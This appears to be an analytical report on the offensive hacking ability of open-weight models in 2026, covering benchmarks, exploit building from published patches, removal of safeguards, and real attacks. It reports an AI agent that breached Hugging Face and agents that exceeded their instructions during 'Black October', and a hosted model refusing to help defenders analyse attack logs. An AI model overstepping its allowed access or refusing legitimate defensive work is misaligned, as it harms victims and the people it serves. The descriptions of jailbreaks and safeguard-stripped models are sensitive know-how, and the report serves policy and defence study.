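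GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), which describes CyberGym as a test of finding known flaws. The security firm noze disputes this in its article *GLM-5.3*, saying the test measures something else. It cites CyberGym's own developers, who reported that only 9 of the 759 crashes models produced proved to be new flaws when people checked them by hand.

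Long attacks are also hard because the model has to get through every step. If it had a 95 per cent chance of getting through each of 32 steps, it would finish the whole attack 19 per cent of the time (0.95^32). At 99 per cent per step, it would finish 72 per cent of the time. Models can retry a failed step, so these figures aren't predictions, but they show how a small gain in reliability at each step can make a model much more likely to finish the attack.

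### Building exploits: from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI models, downloaded GLM-5.2's weights soon after the model's release in June 2026 and tested it on its own servers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in V8, compared with 57.2 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 also solved 39.3 per cent of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 per cent.

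Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench. The top US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 could often crash V8 or get partial control, but it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

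GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model that testers found could do this repeatedly. Japan's AI Safety Institute gave it one attempt of up to 300 exchanges at each of the 41 flaws. The model achieved arbitrary code execution on seven, and on an eighth it could control which instruction the program ran next. GLM-5.2 reached neither level on any flaw, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached one of them once. The institute estimated that running all 41 tasks cost $679, or about $17 each. These results come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), which also gives CAISI's score for GLM-5.3.

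| Model | Score from Japan's institute | Score from CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.0% | 21.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | – | 32%, tested with AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 52.1% | About 61%, best of three attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 32.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | – | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | – | 57.2% |

The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2, which makes the jump to GLM-5.3 more credible. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher partly because CAISI counted the best of three attempts, so that figure does not show that GLM-5.3 had overtaken Mythos Preview. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far but estimated it was about four months behind the leading US systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

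The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 3.8 per cent, far below its predecessor. The records showed that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted anything to the marking program. The institute then made three changes to its software, mainly to how it passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 52.1 per cent with the same weights. Anyone who had trusted the first result would have judged the most dangerous open model of the time to be nearly harmless. An attacker who got the same low score could have made the same changes.

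Even the corrected score doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can break into a computer through Chrome. The institute ran V8 on its own, whereas Chrome isolates it behind further protections. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen descriptions of them, or even exploits, in training. And since every task began with a known flaw, the score doesn't measure the ability to find new ones.

### Anthropic's comparison with its own model

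Anthropic's tests produced the most widely reported result. GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent), according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the web-hosting company Donweb. If the attempts were independent and the two models equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about half the time. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public four months before GLM-5.3 came out, so the result fits CAISI's estimate of the lag.

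Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3…* (2026) reports that a smaller variant, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. That is the cost of one successful attempt. If the variant succeeded at the same rate as the full model did in the 410 attempts, an attacker would need about eight tries on average and spend roughly $170, which is still very little.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has publicly defended restricting its own strongest models. It gains commercially if customers believe that a cheap rival is unsafe. But reporting that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview doesn't help Anthropic sell its own models, and the government institutes found similar strength in GLM-5.3. Anthropic benefits more from the finding, described earlier, that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but never past Claude's. Fasano and colleagues concluded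 that these lax safeguards "significantly increase" what malicious actors can do. Anthropic knows its own safeguards well and may have designed them to stop such techniques, so an outside tester's comparison would be stronger evidence.

Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, although the company's announcement called the model's cyber capabilities "emergent". A developer that doesn't want to publish a strong hacking model can leave out that practice, but general programming skill would still carry over to hacking, as explained earlier.

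### Attacks on simulated networks

Open models have been further behind on complete attacks than on exploits. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best closed models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure the attack could be completed.

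The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten. The scenarios were not identical, but the gap is far larger than that between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. This may be partly because Astra is newer than Mythos Preview, and partly because unreliability is a greater handicap in long attacks than in single exploits.

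Success in at least one attempt is a sensible standard for measuring danger, though a generous one for measuring reliability. Someone with a private copy of the model can keep trying, as long as the failures don't alert the target.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores. In tests where it had planted flaws in open-source programs, code that GLM-5.3 recalled contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what the testers changed. Comparing the two versions won't reveal a flaw that was already in the original, so such tests may exaggerate how well a model finds real flaws. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models. GLM-5.3 often reproduced memorised code even when Irregular told it not to.

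By December the best open-weight model had improved again. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, while Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. One of the networks, Doing Life, imitates a small company that follows basic security advice, with antivirus software on every machine. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on this network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. A difference of one success in ten attempts is no evidence that either model is better. Neither model completed the attack on AISI's hardest network.

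Each successful run by Kimi cost about $42, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). With a 30 per cent chance of success on each run, an attacker would pay about $140 per success if failed runs cost the same. Five runs would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5). These figures apply to a simulated network with the same starting access every time, whereas a real company may notice the first failed attempt.

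When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Nobody outside the company can tell how much difference this made without an unreduced version to compare. The model's remaining abilities still matched those of a closed model that had been at the frontier in June, which suggests that a developer can't easily remove hacking ability from a model that is strong at programming.

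### Turning a published repair into an attack

In October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on current versions of Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a fix before the version that contains it is ready. The fix shows where the flaw is, and users' browsers still have that flaw until they receive the new version.

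Exploiting the patch gap used to take scarce expertise. The team tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it alone, giving it only information that was public when each version came out. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. The team worked in an offline copy of the environment, so it attacked no real users.

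GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The fixes almost certainly came too late to be in the model's training data, so unlike the ExploitBench results, these results can't be explained by memory of old exploits.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, mostly on experiments and building the test environment. Dividing $100,000 among six versions gives nearly $17,000 each. The $1,000 figure is closer to what another attack would cost a group with a working set-up, and the $17,000 figure is closer to what a newcomer might spend per version to repeat the whole project. The team meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but skilled researchers designed the set-up, so the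 study doesn't show that a beginner with $1,000 could do the same.

Firefox has several layers of protection, so attacks on the most recent versions needed both the flaw that Mozilla's repair had revealed and a second, unpublished one. Epoch reported the second flaw and Mozilla repaired it on 27 October, which should make such attacks harder. The $1,000 price therefore applies only to those weeks in autumn 2026, and an attacker would now need to find a replacement for the second flaw.

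Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on them too. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, might succeed. The failure doesn't necessarily conflict with the $20.40 attack on Chrome in Anthropic's tests. An exploit can work against one part of a browser without defeating its other protections, and Epoch required an attack on current versions that ended with a stolen file.

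Closed models can also do this work. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. Given 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, it built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Keeping code secret is therefore a weaker defence than it used to be, although Epoch hasn't tested whether open models can do the same with Windows.

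### Capability, safeguards and downloading

These results are often taken as evidence about the danger of open weights, but several of the testers never downloaded any.

| Test | How the tester used the open model | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights, on CAISI's own servers | Safety training left intact |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Before the weights were public | As Moonshot supplied them |
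| Irregular, GLM-5.3 | The officially released weights | Safety training left intact |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, on Firefox | Through paid services, including Z.ai's | Whatever each provider had in place |
| AISI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Through an API | As released |

Testers did not need to remove the model's refusals in any of these tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Yet it never refused to build an exploit on ten ExploitBench tasks. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro also attempted the attacks that testers set them. Refusals that depend on malicious wording don't prevent such attacks, because a security professional may ask for the same work. Epoch described its Firefox task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards blocked it.

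Z.ai built safeguards for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen of Reuters list systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights, and Le Fil IA reports that unrestricted copies were already circulating online in September.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much downloading the model adds to an attacker's success rate. GLM-5.3 built exploits in 12.2 per cent of attempts, and a private copy without safeguards would give an attacker that rate. With a hosted model, an attacker who got past the safeguards 64 per cent of the time, the lowest rate in Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, would succeed in about 7.8 per cent of attempts (0.64 × 12.2). If the safeguards failed every time, the rate would be 12.2 per cent. Downloading therefore adds between nothing and 4.4 percentage points compared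 with Z.ai's actual safeguards, and would add all 12.2 compared with safeguards that always held.

| How well the hosted model's safeguards work | Success rate through the host | Success rate with a private copy | Added by the download |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always fail | 12.2% | 12.2% | 0 points |
| Attackers get past them 64% of the time | 7.8% | 12.2% | 4.4 points |
| They always hold | 0% | 12.2% | 12.2 points |

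This combines two different tests and assumes that a safeguard is equally likely to stop an easy exploit and a hard one. The bottom row also shows an ideal that few companies reach. The safety organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on almost any request to two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The comparison with other models has a similar weakness. CAISI and AISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer couldn't get Mythos Preview's score of 57.2 per cent, even if Anthropic sold them the model.

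The calculation doesn't account for what providers could do later. After reading Epoch's study, Z.ai could make its own service block such work, and a closed developer could do so for every user at once. Neither company could change a copy on a private machine. Downloadable weights weren't necessary for the attack in the Firefox study, but they make it impossible for any provider to stop such attacks later. The capability thesis explains why GLM-5.3 alarmed people in a way earlier open models had not, but it takes the release thesis to explain why a better filter wouldn't solve the problem.

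### Whether defenders gain more

The same skills also help people defend computers. Z.ai's main argument for GLM-5.3 was that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, not only the organisations that a few American companies select. A hospital or bank may also be unable to send its security logs and details of unpatched flaws to an outside company. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives such uses as a reason to run GLM-5.2 locally, but notes that the organisation must then do its own monitoring and access control.

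Defenders have one advantage, which is that an attacker must succeed against each target separately, while a single repair to a widely used program can protect everyone who installs it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, similarly argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk at SaferAI, calls this overstated.

Open weights also help defenders see what attackers can do. Defenders can run GLM-5.3, the same model criminals can run, against known flaws to learn which ones it can already exploit. Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes combining such results with existing lists of dangerous flaws to decide what to repair first. It hasn't yet tested whether this leads to better decisions, and it warns against postponing a repair just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

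The main reply is that fixes reach users slowly. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one update and an exploit takes two days to build, attackers have about five days before the next update, and longer against anyone who is slow to install it. Updating every three days would cut that to one day. But if attackers could build the exploit in 12 hours, as GLM-5.3 did in its fastest attempt, even a three-day cycle would leave them two and a half days.

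Defenders' success can therefore also help attackers. As AI finds more flaws and people repair them, attackers have more repairs to study, and each one is useful to them until users have it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to send out, moving them from test versions to ordinary users faster, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal. A large browser maker can do this more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small program, or a factory whose machines can't be restarted every week. The team makes no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

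How much a model's ability to build exploits matters depends on what has been holding attackers back. Anthropic's study of published repairs says that building the exploit has historically been the hardest part because few people have the expertise, though finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and resources. If so, GLM-5.3's results on ExploitBench and Firefox show the main obstacle being removed. Joshua Saxe argues instead, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, that most of the criminal economy isn't limited by any single task. He thinks the larger change would come from privately run models that help with many tasks, so that one person could manage a team of AI agents through an entire break-in.

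Both can be right about different attackers. Breaking into an up-to-date browser takes a rare exploit, but a criminal who already has a stolen password doesn't need one and would benefit more from help with the many steps that follow. The tests on simulated networks are a better measure of that help, and open models have improved quickly on them. Downloading also matters more in Saxe's argument than in the exploit tests, because managing dozens of break-ins through a hosted service would leave the provider a long record of suspicious requests, which an attacker can avoid by running the model privately.

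Open-weight models add little for large software companies, which can get vetted access to stronger closed models. They help small teams and volunteer defenders without such access much more, but they also help criminals whom closed services would ban. Whether these defenders or the criminals make better use of an open release depends on how quickly the defenders can fix their software and get the fixes installed.

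## Misuse and defence observed since models were released

### Modified models in circulation

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter *Transformer*. All three tags mean that somebody has removed the model's safeguards. In November Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site for *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, so roughly one in 500 has such a tag. This is only a rough guide to how many models lack safeguards, because one altered model may appear in several compressed versions, each with its own page, and uploaders who want to avoid attention can leave the tags off.

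Altered versions of open-weight models appear quickly. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and within a week one uploader was advertising an "unrestricted" copy. The same uploader had earlier offered a version of GLM-5.3 "abliterated for offensive cyber", which Hugging Face took down in early October. Another of the uploader's GLM-5.3 versions stayed up, although it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that it was designed for those purposes. The company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it removed one hacking model and left others.

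People may have good reasons to download such a model. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the safeguard-removal program Heretic, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that the models help professionals investigate flaws, but calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risk.

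Download counts can't settle this disagreement, because they don't show who downloaded a model or what they did with it. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it, but a single download can serve thousands of people. In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and Florian Brand discuss companies that openly sell API access to models that don't refuse requests. Saxe had predicted an underground market in such services.

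Some attackers use models to target the people who download them. Düzgün found five models that concealed malicious code, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attackers hid a program at the end of the model's file to take remote control of a Windows computer. Later they altered the template that formats each conversation, so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program. A download doesn't show that anybody ran the command, although the article's title refers to "2400+ Victims". The danger comes from trusting a stranger's file, as with any other software, and has little to do with how capable the model is.

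### Sexual abuse imagery

The clearest documented harm from modified open models is child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove such material online, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025 (IWF, *Harm without limits*, 2026). Its analysts put 65 per cent of the AI-generated videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of criminal videos made without AI.

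The 2024 total in the table is calculated from the 14 per cent rise given in the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of reports comes from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-generated images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
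| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |

The apparent growth depends heavily on what one counts. If the 8,029 items include all 3,443 videos, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the number of videos depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. The figures are therefore a minimum for the amount of material that exists and a poor measure of how fast it is growing. Still, changes in searching alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,443, and the IWF notes that many more open-source video models became available in 2025.

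Open weights matter here because they let offenders customise the models. Offenders use low-rank adaptation, the low-compute form of fine-tuning described earlier, to make small add-on files that work with a public model. In December 2025 IWF analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum, including some that reproduced the likeness of known victims. The files run offline on ordinary computers, so removing them from a website doesn't affect the copies people already have. Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic abuse imagery.

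Closed services contribute too. The IWF found abuse images on chatbot services and criticises companies for launching AI tools without adequate safeguards. It is often difficult to trace an image to a particular model, because offenders can remove the data that identifies the model. Even so, the custom models, like Stable Diffusion, show that open-weight models can cause serious harm without being near the frontier.

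### Criminal and state hackers

Security firms and AI companies have published many cases of hackers using language models. Vehent (2026), a security engineer, writes in the blog post *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that nearly all the successes in stopping them depended on a provider that could switch the model off. Microsoft and OpenAI disabled the accounts of five state-linked groups in February 2024. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks. Anthropic shut down a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that had run 80 to 90 per cent autonomously.

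Open-weight models play a larger part in attacks with ARTEX, a Chinese open-source program for testing network security, released in July 2026. Its AI agents can carry out an entire break-in with little human help. ARTEX has no built-in model, so users connect one of their choice. In November the FBI warned that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, energy, health care and other fields, according to gHale (2026), in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*.

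Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) links the data theft to servers that CrowdStrike traced. Vehent reports that the AI-driven ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and to a lesser extent on GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the suspect, possibly a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, also used Anthropic's Claude Code. The attacker therefore used both open and closed models.

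Later in October a group linked to China, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX with DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM", according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The group targeted more than 200 organisations. It used a single control server to attack targets in at least 14 countries within 11 days. CrowdStrike says the group broke into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, an interior ministry in the Middle East and probably a third foreign ministry. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from a government or victim.

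| Case | Model | How the hackers ran it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five state-linked groups, reported in 2024 | OpenAI's closed models | Through accounts | The providers found and closed the accounts |
| Chinese state-sponsored campaign, 2025 | Claude (closed) | Through accounts | Anthropic detected it |
| Russian group APT28, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder (open) | Through Hugging Face's API | Google analysed the malware |
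| South Korean finance, 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 (open), Grok 4.6 and Claude Code (closed) | Not established for the open models | CrowdStrike found files on the attacker's servers |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | DeepSeek (open) and another commercial model | Not established | The group's control server exposed its records |
| China-linked group in hacked cloud systems | Unnamed open-weight models | On the victims' computers | Google observed it |

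Vehent argues, correctly, that account bans no longer work when attackers run open-weight models on their own machines, but it isn't clear that the ARTEX attackers did so. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through an API. If the attackers used that service, DeepSeek could have monitored them and closed their accounts, and they would have had the same help even if the weights had never been public. The malware from APT28, a Russian state group, sent its requests to a hosted copy of Qwen. Only the group in the last row clearly needed the weights, because it ran the models inside cloud systems it had already broken into.

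The attacks relied on familiar techniques. In South Korea, the hacker found a loan-enquiry service and a staff phone system that would return other people's records when given a different identification number. Microsoft investigated a separate ARTEX campaign in which hackers sometimes gained privileged access to a cloud system in under three hours, using methods such as trying common passwords on many accounts. These cases fit Saxe's expectation that models would help criminals most by doing many ordinary tasks, not by supplying rare exploits.

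Many attempts don't necessarily lead to many successes. The headline of a Russian report on ARTEX, *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), puts the return at three useful certificates for 36 billion tokens. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reports that the security firm behind the underlying investigation found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible.

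By December researchers had counted 8,427 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet. Of these, 7,596, or 90 per cent, first appeared after GitHub removed the program, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). ARTEX is ordinary software, but people can copy it as easily as a model's weights, so its spread supports the argument that a takedown cannot undo a release. The number of consoles is not the number of attackers, because some consoles belong to people who may be testing their own networks, and a count by internet address can include the same console twice if its address changes.

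### A defence with an open-weight model

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*. OpenAI researchers had been testing the agent and accidentally allowed it to attack the site, according to *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026). The agent took tens of thousands of automated actions and gained access to some datasets and credentials.

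Hugging Face tried to analyse its records of the attack with a commercially hosted model, which refused on safety grounds. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which helped its staff understand and respond to the attack. Because the model ran locally, Hugging Face also didn't have to send sensitive logs or credentials to another company.

Ng concludes that open models make defence easier. Ng has long supported open models, and Hugging Face's business depends on them, but the incident is still an example of a closed service failing a defender. It is less clear that the solution has to be open weights. A closed provider could loosen its safeguards for verified defenders, and OpenAI and Anthropic already offer registered organisations access for security work. But registration takes time, and a company may not have applied before it is attacked. Even with access, it would have to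 send its records to the provider.

One incident can't show how often defenders need an open model, or how much damage GLM-5.2 prevented here. The incident is also evidence that closed weights aren't sufficient protection, since a model that OpenAI kept on its own servers carried out the attack.

### What caused Black October

"Black October" is a nickname for the wave of security incidents that companies and governments disclosed in October 2026. In *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*, Lake (2026) describes them as a mix of old software flaws, criminal attacks, human error and AI agents that exceeded their instructions.

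| Part of the wave | Reported cause | Known role of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP | Old mistakes in the code, which researchers uncovered with AI | None established |
| Breaches at South Korean financial institutions | A hacker using ARTEX | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, alongside closed models |
| Vapor Panda's espionage campaign | A China-linked group using ARTEX | DeepSeek, alongside another commercial model |
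| Unauthorised actions by AI agents | Anthropic and OpenAI models with access to the live internet | None, since these models were closed |

PHP2Shell caused the most alarm, because an estimated 70 per cent of websites use PHP. Together, the two flaws could let an attacker take over a server without logging in, and they had gone unnoticed for about a decade. PHP's developers published fixes on 21 October. Many website operators took their services offline that day, but Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) stresses that this was a precaution, so the shutdowns are not evidence of successful attacks.

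*PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz, who helped disclose the flaws, said frontier AI models had made it much easier to turn the old mistake into a working exploit. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable models, and in October those were closed. The article also says the Dutch national cybersecurity centre was among those that took their own sites offline.

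Real attacks followed within days. On 21 October CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had seen no exploitation, but by 26 October it had added the flaws to its list of vulnerabilities being used by attackers. A suspected China-linked group took control of 25 servers and entered a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 compromised firewalls. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a breach at a European government body in which attackers obtained password data, with signs that they had used AI agents.

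Signs of AI use don't show which model was used. In tests, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, so it might have helped someone do the same with PHP. This makes it reasonable to suspect that someone used open weights, but it isn't evidence that anyone did. PHP2Shell has been publicly attributed to frontier models, which suggests closed ones. The clearest links to open-weight models are in the South Korean breaches and Vapor Panda's campaign, and in both the hackers also used at least one other commercial model.

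The underlying problem would exist with either kind of model. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI makes old flaws easier to find and exploit, while defence hasn't sped up. People also disagreed about how serious the wave was. CrowdStrike wrote on 23 October that obstacles to using PHP2Shell would probably limit immediate widespread attacks. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

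### Lambert's prediction and revision

In early October, before most of these disclosures, Lambert treated GLM-5.3 as a test of the warnings about open weights. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, and Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, with little visible change. Lambert concluded that an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have increased the number of attacks but left the world "more or less fine".

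Lambert accused the leading critics of open weights of making a falsifiable prediction that current open models would cause unprecedented harm by crippling computer infrastructure. Critics replied that they had never predicted a true disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited statements from April. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written more cautiously that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe".

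By 30 October, after PHP2Shell, Lambert still largely held the earlier view but was "nervous about it". Lambert now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, difficult change in how the whole industry maintains software, and gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without exaggerating. Lambert also pointed out that a criminal with GLM-5.3's attack on Firefox would still have to get people to visit a malicious web page.

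It was too early to learn much from the test. If someone thought there was a 30 per cent chance that GLM-5.3 would cause a major visible disaster within a year, and a 20 per cent chance that such a disaster, if it was coming, would appear in the first five weeks, then five quiet weeks should lower their estimate only to about 26 per cent (0.24 ÷ 0.94). If the disaster had a 70 per cent chance of appearing within six months, six quiet months would lower the estimate from 30 to about 11 per cent (0.09 ÷ 0.79). The South Korean attacks, in which GLM-5.3 played a supporting role, were also under way by late September, so the first five weeks were not entirely quiet.

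If GLM-5.3 causes little harm this autumn, that also wouldn't show that publishing Mythos's weights in April would have been safe. Selected defenders had already spent months using Mythos to find flaws by the time GLM-5.3 came out. Had the weights been published in April, attackers would have started at the same time as defenders. Little harm from GLM-5.3 could therefore mean either that the abilities were less dangerous than people feared or that delaying attackers' access worked.

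Black October doesn't settle the matter either. To count it as the predicted harm, a critic of open release would have to show that open weights contributed substantially to it. A supporter could call it a disruption rather than a disaster, because Lambert never set a threshold between the two. A better test would define in advance which harms count, how large they must be, when they must occur by, and what evidence would link them to an open-weight model.

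### Why private use is hard to trace

That link is the hardest part to establish, because the developer receives no records when somebody runs a model privately. Saxe sees this lack of records as the main attraction of open models for attackers, since a closed service's records can reveal an attacker's methods and targets long after an attack.

Published cases are weak evidence of which kind of model hackers use more. Suppose hackers run 100 campaigns with closed models and 100 with private copies of open ones. Providers detect 30 per cent of the closed-model campaigns, and investigators identify the model in 5 per cent of the open-model ones. The public record will then contain six times as many closed-model cases as open-model cases, 30 against five, even though hackers used both equally.

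The known open-weight cases came to light in ways a careful attacker could have avoided. In South Korea, the attacker left configuration files where CrowdStrike could recover them. Vapor Panda's control server exposed the group's records. Check Point looked inside ARTEX operators' consoles. These investigations probably give a better picture of careless hackers than of skilled ones.

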